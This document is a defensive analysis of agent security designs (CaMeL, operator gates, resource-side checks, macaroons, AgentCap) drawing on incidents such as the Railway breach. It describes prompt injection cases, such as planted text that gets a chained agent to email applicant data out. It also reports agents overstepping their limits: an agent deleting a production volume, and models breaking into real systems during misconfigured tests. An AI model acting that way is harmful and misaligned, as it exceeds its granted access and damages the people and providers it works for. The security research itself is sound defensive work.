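Agents complete fewer harmless tasks with CaMeL. Xu and colleagues found that agents completed 24.9% of them with CaMeL and 59.4% without it. Li and colleagues measured a loss of 23.2 percentage points on a larger model, Qwen3-max, and the agent took about 13 times as long. In *SecureClaw* (2026), agents completed 29 of 97 harmless tasks with CaMeL and 59 with the paper's own defence. All three papers present a rival to CaMeL, so their results call for some caution, but they agree that the loss is large.

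Part of the loss comes from models that can't write a working program. This happened in 68% of runs with one small model in Xu and colleagues' test. Better models should reduce this part of the loss. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, tested an extended version of CaMeL and found a smaller loss with stronger models.

But they ran CaMeL without any data policies, and the policies reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) measured this effect on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with its policy checks off and 18 of 48 with them on. There were only 16 different tasks, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. A better model can't eliminate the drop, because some tasks need the flow of data that the policy forbids. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay the bill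 in a file, the account number has to come from a document that an outsider may have written.

Later designs relax the tracking. Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), hides data from the main model only when reading it would restrict what the agent could do next. With policy checks off, FIDES reduced completed tasks by only 6.3%. However, Garby and colleagues note that it doesn't track secrets that leak through a program's choice of what to do next. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that rearranging a system of agents can recover only some of the lost usefulness.

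Before it reads anything from outside, Garby and colleagues' own agent can declare that it will trust a particular source. The agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2 and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking the source doesn't help in such cases because the user told the agent to trust the file.

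### Paths around the gate

The best argument for an operator gate is that it can follow a whole task across services. In Silverlock's example, the ledger database would receive a permitted read request, and the processor would receive a support case from a genuine customer. Neither service has access to the other's request, but the operator has access to both and can block the support case because of what the agent read earlier.

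The gate has that advantage only if every action goes through it, and the PocketOS agent sent its deletion request from the command line. Cloudflare's network control is meant to cover such requests, and would have blocked this one unless the task's template allowed connections to Railway. If the task had needed Railway for something else, the network control might not have been enough, because it can usually identify an encrypted request's destination but not its contents. PocketOS would also have had to know about the old token on disk and remove it.

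A gate can also fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the applicant database ended up in the summary. The first two agents treated it as data, but the third received the summary as part of its orders and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. When the team sent instructions and data through separate channels, no attack succeeded in its tests. But an operator can do this only if it controls all the agents. Its network control also can't restrict the connections made by a tool server that another company runs.

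The gate can also have faults. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's retry loop runs outside the part of the program that tracks data, so an attacker could use repeated attempts to extract a secret one bit at a time.

More fundamentally, a gate protects only against agents whose operators install it. Mellafe Zuvic's audit suggests that many developers would have to add one themselves, and an attacker who runs their own agent with a stolen token has no reason to. A provider therefore can't assume that the agents using its resources have a gate.

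Even Cloudflare's design depends partly on the provider, because its key-bound credential is useless to a thief only if the service that receives it checks for the key. A service that accepts ordinary bearer tokens, as Railway did, doesn't do this.

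## The case for checks at the resource

A provider can't count on its callers to have good models or gates, but it does decide whether to carry out each request. The argument for putting the check there has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The harms in question pass through some resource, such as a database, a mailbox or a payment account.
2. The resource's provider controls every path to it.
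3. The provider can tell allowed requests from forbidden ones without knowing what the agent is.
4. So a check at the resource holds for careless, deceived, hostile and unknown agents alike.

Checks at the resource don't depend on how well models behave, so a provider wouldn't have to revise them each time a new model came out.

### Origins in shared computers

The US Air Force had a similar problem in 1972. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it feared that some of them would write programs to read secrets they had no clearance for. Locked rooms and guards didn't help, because these people already had legitimate access. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) concluded that the part of the system that controls how programs run had to restrict each program to what its user was authorised to use.

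Anderson's design is called a *reference monitor*. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor looks the request up in a table. Users and programs are the rows, the things they might use are the columns, and each cell lists the permitted actions, such as reading or writing. If the cell doesn't include writing, the program can't write, whoever made it and for whatever reason. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does this:

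- nobody can tamper with it
- every request goes through it
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), made the second requirement a general principle called *complete mediation*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They applied it to start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. They were also wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier approval, since the permission may have changed.

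Security guidance for AI agents now includes this principle. OWASP, a community that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has a category for damaging actions that a model takes "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* cites complete mediation by name and recommends that the systems receiving requests authorize them. It also recommends giving agents fewer tools and having people approve serious actions, so checks at the resource are one layer among several. The category rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Google's guidance for app developers, Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, similarly tells them to have backend services double-check every request.

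*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a way for agents to sign their requests, so that a resource can decide what to allow based on who the agent is. It is one person's draft and not yet a standard.

### Harm after the data has left

Some harms involve no resource, such as when an agent gives its user dangerous medical advice in conversation. Supporters of checks at the resource can fairly set such cases aside, because their argument is about what agents do to systems that other people run.

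Leaks are a harder problem for checks at the resource. An agent with permission to read a customer list and to post on a public website can post the list there, and each provider will have carried out a permitted request. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of someone who shows income records to a tax adviser but doesn't want them passed on to a firm that prepares mailing lists. They found few computer systems that kept control of information after releasing it, and those were incomplete. CaMeL and its successors track data after release, but only inside software that the operator runs.

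A provider can respond by releasing less. Saltzer and Schroeder mention systems that let a user see the average of the values in a file but none of the individual values. An agent that needs only a total could receive just the total, so it would have no list to post.

Even this needs care, because answers can be combined. If ten employees earn $50,000 on average, and the nine without Ana earn $48,000 on average, then Ana earns 10 × $50,000 − 9 × $48,000 = $68,000. Many tasks also require the records themselves, and then the provider can check each read but can't control what happens to the records afterward.

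### Paths the provider overlooks

Providers own the paths to their resources, but they don't always check all of them, as the missing undo period in Railway's API showed.

Anderson found a similar gap in the HIS 635, a commercial computer of the time. Its hardware kept each program inside its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for jobs such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. The operating system could not serve as the reference monitor itself, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to test completely.

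A modern cloud platform is even larger, and providers don't yet check every path through it. However, only the provider can do so. For example, only Railway could add an undo period to its API, which left PocketOS with no way to add one itself. An operator can add checks to the routes its own agents use, but it can't close a route that outsiders might use.

The provider can put a small piece of code in front of each kind of resource and send every request through it, so only that code has to be small enough to test, not the whole platform. This is easier in a new system than in an old one. Anderson thought adding security to an existing system was unlikely to work, and many providers have old interfaces that customers still use.

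### What a request leaves out

The weakest part of the argument is the premise that a provider can tell allowed requests from forbidden ones. A request usually leaves out the reason for it, as the deletion request to Railway did.

When hidden text tricks an email assistant into forwarding private correspondence, the mail service receives a valid request from an assistant that the user has allowed to send messages. It may get fifty similar requests from the same assistant that day, all of which the user wants. However carefully the service checks, it can't reliably tell the bad request from the others, because the difference lies in a conversation that the service never received.

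A provider can close an overlooked path by itself, but it has to get a missing purpose from the user or the operator, because only they know it.

Defenders reply that the user can turn the purpose into a permission beforehand. OWASP uses the example of an assistant that summarises incoming email. If the user gives it read-only access, the mail service can refuse every attempt to send, without knowing which model the assistant uses or whether anyone has fooled it. This works for tasks that fit the available permissions, but a mail service can't check a rule like "send only the replies I would approve of".

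The provider can also check its own records, such as which environment a volume belongs to, and compare a request with what the account normally does. But unusual behaviour is often legitimate, so a provider that guesses at intent will sometimes break the systems of honest customers. *Incident Report: February 11, 2026* (Over, 2026) describes how new anti-fraud rules at Railway wrongly flagged customers' workloads, including databases, and shut them down.

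The provider has to know whose authority the agent is using, even if it doesn't have to know which model is behind it. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Signed requests like those in Hardt's draft would help, because a thief who copied an ordinary API key couldn't produce the signature. They wouldn't help with the email assistant, since an agent that has been fooled still signs its requests the same way.

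### One rule, unequal attackers

Even if a provider has the right rule on every path, some agents are better than others at finding mistakes in the check. A careless agent may give up after a refusal or try something similar, while a hostile one can send thousands of variations until the check handles one wrongly.

In two cases, capable agents broke into real systems even though nobody wanted them to, and the defences at the resource failed. Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organisations between April and July 2026, during security tests that were set up incorrectly, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, says that OpenAI's test agents, running with reduced safeguards, carried out an intrusion that the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed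 in July.

Testing can't rule out such failures. When a "tiger team", a group that tests a system by trying to break into it, fails to get in, Anderson writes, the only conclusion is that the system's security is unknown. The same caution applies to both a provider's checks and Anthropic's perfect score in its browsing test. Because testing leaves this uncertainty, Anderson wanted the mechanism to be small enough to analyze completely, which nobody can yet do with a large language model.

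So a check at the resource doesn't get weaker when the caller has no safeguards, which is a more defensible conclusion than the overstated "holds for all agents alike." When the provider fixes a flaw, the fix also applies to every caller at once, including those whose operators do nothing.

### Controls that need no new token

Some bad requests will therefore get through, either because the provider can't tell they are bad or because the check has a flaw. Providers can limit the damage without issuing a new kind of token.

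Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is one check at the resource. It gives the customer time to notice a mistaken deletion and undo it, so the provider doesn't have to judge each request. But the agent's token must not also be able to permanently erase deleted data, because an agent determined to delete something could then do so with one more request.

Rate limits cap how many actions a caller can take in a given period. OWASP suggests one for the part of a mail service that sends messages, and says it won't prevent misuse but will reduce the damage and leave more time to discover it. The maximum number of actions is the limit multiplied by the time until someone stops the agent. If a service allows 20 messages an hour and the user notices and stops the agent after six and a half hours, it can have sent at most 130 messages. The limit helps a lot if the messages are spam, but hardly at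 all if the first one contains a password.

Limits on amount work the same way for money or computing time. A provider can set them better than an operator can, because it can add up all activity on an account, including requests from machines the operator doesn't know about. But a limit can also stop legitimate work. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that many AI providers don't limit how much text a customer can process, to avoid interrupting work whose volume is hard to predict.

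With staged changes, a provider applies a large change to a small part of the system first and checks for problems before continuing. Railway's faulty anti-fraud rules affected less than 3% of its fleet because Railway was introducing them in stages. Railway's own staff made that change, but a provider could stage customers' requests too. If an agent asked an online shop's platform to change 50,000 prices, the platform could change 500 and hold the rest until the next day. This wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because a single volume can't be deleted in stages.

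For the most serious actions, the provider can ask for a second confirmation. Saltzer and Schroeder compare this to a bank's safe-deposit box, which takes two keys to open. If different people hold the keys, no single accident or deception is enough to open the box. They also describe the *prescript*, a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is needed.

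At a provider, this could work as follows:

1. The agent asks to delete a volume.
2. The provider finds that the volume is in a production environment and puts the request on hold.
3. It notifies a person through a channel that the agent can't use.
4. It deletes the volume only if that person confirms.

The third step matters most. If the provider sends the confirmation to a mailbox that the agent manages, the agent holds both keys.

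The provider can also write a question that is much easier to answer correctly than one from a harness that has only the volume's ID. Railway could have asked whether the customer wanted to delete the live production database along with its backups.

Approval fatigue remains a problem, because each provider decides separately when to ask for approval. A company that uses 40 services, each of which asks once a month, would get more than one request a day. That is probably manageable if providers ask only about serious actions, but no provider can see how often the others ask.

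### The Railway breach of October 2026

Six months after the PocketOS deletion, Railway faced a deliberate attack. Railway was one of at least nine AI developer platforms that disclosed security incidents that October, according to Read and McCarthy (2026) in *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, written for the security company Wiz.

The intruders used "abliterated" models, which are models stripped of their refusals. Cooper and colleagues credit Wiz with this finding. Railway couldn't rely on refusals or an operator gate to stop these agents, so anything that could stop them had to be in its own systems.

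Some of those systems worked as intended. The intruders obtained a credential that Railway's servers use when building customers' software. They tried it on various other internal systems and at first failed. An alert about unusual requests to one service brought in an engineer six and a half hours after the initial break-in. Railway then replaced the credential and restricted which services its build servers could reach. These checks worked against a model without refusals just as they would have against any other caller.

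But one internal service, which schedules the build work, treated any holder of the credential as a trusted client, though Railway had meant the credential only for completing builds. The service checked that the credential was genuine but not whether its holder was allowed to make the request. Anderson had warned about this problem in 1972, when computers in military networks accepted each other's messages on the "questionable basis" that the other computer was secure.

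The service's mistake helped the intruders learn enough about Railway's systems to find a second way in. Railway removed them on the morning of 21 October, about 26 hours after the first break-in. By then they had decrypted stored variables, which can include passwords and API keys, from at most 1.85% of customers' workspaces, or about 100,000.

The scheduling service broke the principle of complete mediation, so supporters of checks at the resource can correctly say that the breach shows what happens without it. But that defence would excuse any failure. How often providers manage to apply the principle matters just as much, and nine disclosures in a month are a bad sign, though they don't give a failure rate, because platforms that kept intruders out had nothing to disclose.

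The breach also shows a risk of relying on the provider. Saltzer and Schroeder advise keeping shared mechanisms to a minimum, because every user depends on them and a fault in one can harm everybody. The fault at Railway exposed up to 100,000 workspaces, while a fault in PocketOS's own gate would have exposed only PocketOS.

Railway believes the intruders were after its customers' keys for AI services. Whoever ended up with the stolen keys ran up about $740,000 in charges, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*. Like the mail service, the AI companies received requests that used valid keys for their intended purpose. A spending limit on each key would have capped the loss without anyone having to identify the caller.

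The remedy was also at the resource. Railway told customers that it had asked the AI companies to revoke all the keys (Cooper, 2026, *Security Disclosure*). Revoking a key at the service that accepts it disables every copy, including stolen ones, which no safeguard in the customer's own agent could do.

It also disables the customer's copy. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that withdrawing access immediately can severely disrupt legitimate users. Railway advised all its customers to replace every stored key, but it had paused deployments, so they couldn't release new versions of their software. It restored builds for all customers late on 22 October and has promised to cover any fraudulent charges that the AI companies won't refund.

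## Capability tokens and object capabilities

Besides revoking stolen keys, a provider can limit the damage from theft in advance by issuing tokens that allow very little. A strict way to do this is the *capability*, which computer scientists have worked on since 1966. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names an object and grants the right to use it.

### The compiler that overwrote a billing file

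Hardy made the best-known argument for capabilities in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). In about 1977, Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, gave a compiler permission to write to files in its directory, SYSX, so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user entered the name of the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler destroyed the billing records.

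The operating system applied its rules correctly, because the request came from the compiler, which had the right to write to BILL even though the user did not.

A tighter *access control list*, which records who may do what to each file, would have protected BILL but not STAT. If Tymshare had let the compiler write only to STAT, a user could still have named STAT as the debugging file and destroyed the statistics. The compiler needed to write to STAT for its own purposes but never for a user's, and a list of programs and files can't express that difference.

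Hardy also explains why the compiler couldn't just check the names it received. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, some users could legitimately write to SYSX, and the programmers had written the code before SYSX existed. Tymshare tried adding a command that let a program choose whether to use its own authority or the user's, but some programs soon needed more than two choices. By the end, Hardy used fourteen "ands" and "ors" to state when a program could open a file.

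With capabilities, Tymshare would give the compiler a capability to STAT, and the user would supply a capability to the output file instead of its name. The compiler would use the first to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. A user who can't write to BILL has no capability to it, and so can't pass one to the compiler.

The PocketOS deletion had a similar structure. The agent sent Railway a token and, separately, a volume ID. The token worked for everything in the account, so the agent needed only the volume's ID to delete it. A capability to edit one web domain would have given the agent no way to refer to a volume.

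### How a program gets a capability

In the *object-capability model*, every piece of running software is an object, and one object can act on another only by sending a message along a reference it holds. A program can type any file name it likes, but it can't make up a reference, because the operating system or programming language prevents it. An object can get a reference in four ways:

- **Initial conditions:** it held the reference when the system started.
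- **Parenthood:** it created the other object and received the first reference to it.
- **Endowment:** its creator gave it some of the creator's own references.
- **Introduction:** an object that held references to both of them sent it one.

Suppose a support agent starts a helper and gives it a reference to one customer's record. The helper can't open a second record unless a component that can already reach both the helper and that record passes it a reference. An engineer can therefore follow the references to work out the most the helper could ever do, without knowing anything about the model inside it.

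### Objections about revocation and confinement

Miller, Yee and Shapiro answer two common objections in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003). One is that nobody can take a capability back, because the holder keeps it. They agree that the holder keeps the reference, but show how to make it useless.

Suppose a company wants to lend a contractor's agent access to a calendar. It creates a small object that forwards messages to the calendar, gives the agent a reference to this forwarder, and keeps the ability to turn it off. When the company turns the forwarder off, the agent still has its reference, but messages sent through it no longer reach the calendar. This also cuts off anyone the agent shared the reference with, because they only have a reference to the forwarder.

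An object can pass a capability only to something it already has a reference to. If no references lead out of a group of objects, no capability can leave the group. This is the reply to the other objection, that capabilities spread out of control because any holder can pass them on.

Boebert had argued against this in 1984 with an example. A program without clearance to read secret files has a capability to write to a public file, and it stores that capability in the file. A program with clearance reads the file, picks up the capability and uses it to copy secrets into the public file. Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only if programs can store capabilities as ordinary data. Most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so permission to read a file's text doesn't include permission to take capabilities out of it.

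That reply doesn't help with tokens on the internet, because a token is a string of characters that an agent can paste into an email, a log file or a prompt. Miller and colleagues compare such schemes to physical keys, which people can copy and give to anyone, and accept that the confinement objection applies to keys. They put SPKI, an older system of signed certificates, in this group. A web token can grant rights as narrow as a capability's, but its issuer can't control where copies go.

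Revocation works better, because the provider receives every request and can do the forwarder's job itself.

### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a token whose holder can narrow its permissions without contacting the service that issued it. Narrowing a capability before passing it on is called *attenuation*.

Macaroons use HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and produces a short code. Someone without the key can't produce the right code for a new message or work backward from a code to the key.

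The service chooses a secret key *K* and an identifier *id* for the token, and computes

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*).

For each restriction *c*ᵢ, whoever adds it computes

*s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ).

Each code is therefore the key for the next one. The finished macaroon contains the identifier, the list of restrictions and only the last code, *s*ₙ.

When a request arrives, the service uses the identifier to find *K*, recomputes the chain and compares the result with *s*ₙ. It then checks that the request satisfies every restriction, and treats any restriction it doesn't recognise as failed.

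A holder has *s*ₙ, which is all it needs to add restriction *n* + 1. To remove restriction *n*, it would need *s*ₙ₋₁, the key used to compute *s*ₙ, and recovering that key would mean running HMAC backward. For the same reason, the holder can't edit a restriction already in the chain. Adding a looser restriction has no effect, because the stricter one still applies.

### A refund right passed to a second agent

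Suppose a payment provider gives a shop's support agent a macaroon with one restriction, *c*₁: "action = refund". At 14:00, customer 318 complains about a late delivery, and the support agent hands the case to a second agent. First, its harness adds three restrictions:

- *c*₂: customer = 318
- *c*₃: amount ≤ $50
- *c*₄: time < 14:10

The harness starts from *s*₁, computes *s*₂, *s*₃ and *s*₄, and sends the second agent the identifier, the four restrictions and *s*₄. The payment provider takes no part in this. The table shows how the provider would treat the second agent's requests.

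| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| $40 to customer 318 at 14:05 | Accepted |
| $40 to customer 902 at 14:05 | Refused, because *c*₂ fails |
| The same request with *c*₂ deleted from the list | Refused, because the recomputed code no longer equals *s*₄ |
| $80 to customer 318, with "amount ≤ $500" added | Refused, because *c*₃ still applies |
| $40 to customer 318 at 14:12 | Refused, because *c*₄ fails |

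Like ScopeGate's ceiling, the $50 limit applies to each request separately. To limit the total, the provider would have to record the amount spent with each token.

The harness also has to keep *s*₁ secret, since anyone who has it can start again from the broad right. The harness should narrow the right in ordinary code and take the customer number from the shop's records. If the model chose the number, hidden text in the complaint could change it.

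Macaroons can also require confirmation from another service. For example, the shop might want a person to approve the refund. Its harness would generate a new key and encrypt one copy for the payment provider and another for an approval service, along with the condition to be met. Once a person approved the refund, the approval service would use the key to issue a second macaroon, and the agent would have to present both. The payment provider can check both macaroons without any relationship with the approval service. The second macaroon can carry its own restrictions, such as expiring after a minute.

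The method is fast. On a server of the time, Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for one HMAC and 458 for one signature with RSA, a common public-key method. They say that efficiency and ease of adoption are macaroons' only real advantages over earlier certificate systems. A disadvantage is that only the issuing service can check a macaroon, because checking requires *K*, and anyone who has *K* can also forge one. Madden (2024) cites the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons, but also shows that the usual fields of an OAuth token can serve as restrictions.

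With macaroons, customers of a provider like Railway could choose the limits on any token themselves, for example by adding "operation = edit domain". Railway would still have to do most of the work, which is defining such restrictions and enforcing them at every path to its resources.

### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies capability tokens to language-model agents. The model proposes a tool call and declares a purpose for it. A policy engine, which is ordinary software, decides whether to issue a signed token for the call. A gateway checks the token before passing the call to the tool.

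The token has thirteen fields:

| Subject | Fields |
|---|---|
| Holder | Token identifier, agent, session |
| Permitted use | Action, resource, declared purpose |
| Limits | Time of issue, expiry, number of calls |
| Conditions at issue | Agent's trust score, permissions it had to hold already, permissions it may not combine |
| Record | Reference to an entry in the audit log |

In the banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The agent must already hold permission to read the balance, and the declared purpose must be paying a bill or sending a payment. The model could declare a false purpose, so AgentCap also checks where the recipient value came from. If the recipient appears only in untrusted text, such as a transaction note, the policy engine does not issue the token. ScopeGate instead compares such values with a fixed list.

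An agent can delegate a token to another agent in the same session. If *a* is the action, *r* the resource, *b* the number of calls, *e* the expiry and *d* how many more times agents may delegate it, the new token must satisfy

*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*.

Because *d* has to fall with each delegation, every chain of delegations ends. The five conditions are easy to check but less flexible than a macaroon. An agent with a right to refund all customers couldn't delegate a right to refund only customer 318, because the resource has to stay the same. The policy engine would have to issue a separate token for that customer.

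#### What the gateway has to remember

A signature protects the information the policy engine put in the token when issuing it. It can't show how many calls remain, since an agent could use a single-call token and then present it again. The gateway therefore has to store the number of calls remaining and any revocations. AgentCap also tracks which permissions each session holds and where values came from.

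It also updates a trust score for each agent. By default the score starts at 0.8, falls by 30% after each refusal or suspicious result, and recovers by 1% of its distance from 1 after each normal result. Three bad results in a row lower the starting score to 0.274, which is below the threshold of 0.3, so the agent loses all its permissions.

With these settings, one refusal lowers an agent's score from 0.8 to 0.56, and the banking policy requires 0.8 for sending money. The agent would need 79 normal results to get back to 0.8, even if the refusal was caused by an error in the policy.

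#### How well it worked

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap with two models on 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, another prompt injection benchmark. Each cell shows the result without AgentCap, then with it.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
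| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 69.92% |

Without attacks, the share of completed tasks fell by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. Researchers measured a much larger drop for CaMeL on AgentDojo, though with different models.

The absence of successful attacks against GPT-5.4 is partly due to the model itself, because attacks on GPT-4o still got through gaps in the same policies. Some used values that the policy didn't protect, and others arrived through fields that nobody had marked as untrusted. A third group only required the model to write something, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. An attacker who looked for such gaps might find one that works against GPT-5.4 too, but Suresh and Gao leave adaptive attackers to future work. They also ran each condition only once.

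People wrote AgentCap's policies for each benchmark based on its tools and user tasks, then froze them before the test. A company whose users ask for unexpected things would probably see more wrongful refusals. With GPT-4o, Progent let through about as many attacks as AgentCap but completed only 59.64% of user tasks under attack. The model itself wrote Progent's policies, so part of AgentCap's lead may come from people writing better policies than the model.

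The benchmarks also don't show how much the tokens themselves contributed. In a small scripted test, AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls. A simpler version, which limited only the lifetime of tokens and the number of calls, let eight calls through before its token ran out. This suggests the checks on purpose and origin provided most of the protection against injection. There is even less evidence on delegation, though AgentCap refused all nine scripted attempts to expand a delegated right or reuse it in another session.

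AgentCap was tested as an operator gate, on the assumption that an attacker can't bypass it. But anyone with the issuer's public key can verify its signatures, so a provider could run the gateway in front of the resource. Checking a chain of three delegations took about 0.15 milliseconds, so speed wouldn't be an obstacle. However, the provider would have to keep the live records for every customer's agents.

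### Tokens tied to an identity

AgentCap covers agents that share one policy engine. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, Accenture Labs, 2026) proposes capability tokens for agents run by different companies.

In one example, a user gives a coordinating agent called Atlas a budget of $5,000 for a trip to Paris. Atlas gives a flight agent, Skyway, a token for up to $1,500 that lets it hold seats but not pay for them. Once the user approves the plan, Atlas revokes the tokens for holding and issues new ones for booking, with more exact amounts. Each token refers to the one it came from, so an airline can follow the chain back to the user and refuse any step that adds rights. If the user revokes Atlas's token, every token derived from it stops working too.

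Each token also names the agent it is for. A service can ask that agent to sign a random string with its private key, so a thief who copied only the token couldn't use it. DPoP does something similar for OAuth tokens. The agent's keys stay in a *credential wallet*, a separate program that signs on the agent's behalf, and the model never receives them.

Subramanian and Sengupta present a design but no measurements. Their tokens can express more than AgentCap's, which makes them harder to check. A computer can easily confirm that $1,500 is less than $5,000, but not that "flights suitable for the trip" is narrower than "a holiday in Paris". The design leaves each field of business to decide what counts as narrower.

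Checking each link separately also doesn't catch overspending in total. If Atlas gave four agents $1,500 each, every token would be within Atlas's $5,000 limit, but together the agents could spend $6,000. AgentCap's rule for call budgets likewise compares a new token only with the one it came from. Someone has to count spending across the whole tree, and in the travel example only the user's bank or card company receives every payment. Signed payment mandates, which record what a user has agreed to buy, have the same problem.

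By contrast, Subramanian and Sengupta consider it good for privacy that an airline doesn't learn from a request why someone is travelling. A narrow token partly makes up for the missing purpose, because it lets the airline enforce the user's limits without knowing the reason for them.

### Stolen tokens and revocation

A macaroon is a bearer token unless someone adds a restriction that ties it to a device or address. A thief who copied the second agent's refund token could only send refunds of up to $50 to customer 318 until 14:10. The support agent's original token allows much more, so attenuation limits the harm from theft of the tokens passed on, but not from theft of the original.

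Tying a token to a key makes a copied token useless without the key. This doesn't help if the attacker controls the computer that runs the wallet, or if hidden text leads the agent to ask the wallet for a signature, because the service still gets a genuine proof from the right agent.

Subramanian and Sengupta describe a trade-off in revocation. If a service can check a token entirely by itself, without contacting anyone, the issuer has almost no way to cancel it. They suggest three ways around this:

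- Tokens expire after about five minutes and the agent has to renew them, so a revoked token stops working at the next renewal. A thief has up to five minutes.
- The service checks every token in the chain with its issuer. Revocation is quick, but long chains take longer to check.
- The issuer publishes a compact mathematical summary of the valid tokens, and services check against it. This needs complicated cryptography.

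The trade-off is milder for a provider that issues its own tokens and checks them at its own resource. It can keep a database row for each macaroon and revoke the macaroon by deleting its row. The provider has to maintain that database across all its servers, but if it tracks spending, it needs something similar anyway.

### Choosing narrow rights in advance

Somebody has to decide what each token allows. The security company Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) notes that an agent connected to a file system, a database, an email account and a command line can use all four in every task, so hidden text in an email can trigger a command. Semgrep proposes that agents request capabilities for one task at a time. An agent asked to summarise the first quarter's reports would get permission to read that folder for five minutes. If the agent followed an instruction in a report to delete all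 files, the server would refuse the request because the agent had no capability to delete files.

This works well when the agent makes its request before it reads anything from outside. But in many tasks, such as fixing a fault, the agent often learns what it needs only as it works. The PocketOS agent, for example, ran into its credential problem partway through. An agent in that position would have to ask for more rights, possibly after reading planted text. Semgrep's server would grant only what its policy allows, so the operator or provider still has to write that policy. If a person decides instead, approval fatigue becomes a problem again.

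Narrow rules can also conflict. AgentCap includes a program that checks a policy for conflicts before anyone uses it. In a customer service policy with eight permissions, the program found that no agent could delete a customer, because one rule required a permission that another prohibited. Eight permissions make 28 pairs to check, and 40 would make 780, so people are unlikely to find such conflicts by reading the policy.

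Moving existing services to capabilities creates another risk. In the second of Semgrep's three proposed stages, servers accept capabilities but fall back on the old broad permissions when a request has none. During that stage, an attacker can leave out the capability to use the old permissions. Railway's check on OAuth permissions had the same gap, since it didn't apply to older tokens. Hardy reported that some systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained.

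### Misusing a right the agent should have

Capabilities solved Hardy's problem because the compiler was ordinary code. Its programmers could make it use one capability for statistics and the other for debugging every time. Miller and colleagues say that capabilities make it possible to avoid confusion, but that a program still has to keep track of what each one is for.

A language model can't do that reliably, because an outsider's text can influence which capability it uses. Semgrep's claim that capabilities mean "no confused deputies" is therefore too strong for agents. For instance, the email assistant tricked into forwarding private letters would hold valid capabilities to read and send email.

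The operator can split the work so that the agent that reads outside mail has no capability to send. The provider can restrict sending to certain recipients. Neither measure helps when one agent has to read a stranger's message and answer it, but a capability still limits the loss regardless of what the model does. If customer 318 lied about the late delivery, the shop loses $50, or whatever total the provider enforces.

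### The cryptography underneath

AgentCap and the Accenture proposal rely on public-key signatures, in which the issuer signs with a private key and anyone can check the signature with a public one. An attacker who could forge these signatures could write a token with any rights, no matter how carefully the issuer had attenuated the real ones. A provider could still refuse forged tokens by keeping a list of every token it had issued, but it would have to look up each token it received.

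This became a practical concern in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found flaws in some widely used internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics, not in one company's software. The companies say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. They haven't named the algorithms or published their methods. They plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027.

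Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the weaknesses affect agent tokens. AgentCap signs with Ed25519 and the Accenture proposal with ECDSA, both of which use elliptic curves. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who was briefed on the discovery and advises people to assume that it affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. His advice is sensible for planning, but it doesn't confirm that anyone can forge these signatures.

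Macaroons are less exposed, because HMAC uses a shared secret and no public key. But they usually travel over encrypted connections that rely on public-key methods, and someone who could break the encryption could copy a macaroon on its way to the service.

Short lifetimes help here too. The US National Security Agency warns, in the advisory that Tsai quotes, that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A refund token that expired at 14:10 would be useless by the time they decrypted it, but an API key that never expires would still work.

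## OAuth permissions and agent identity at the service

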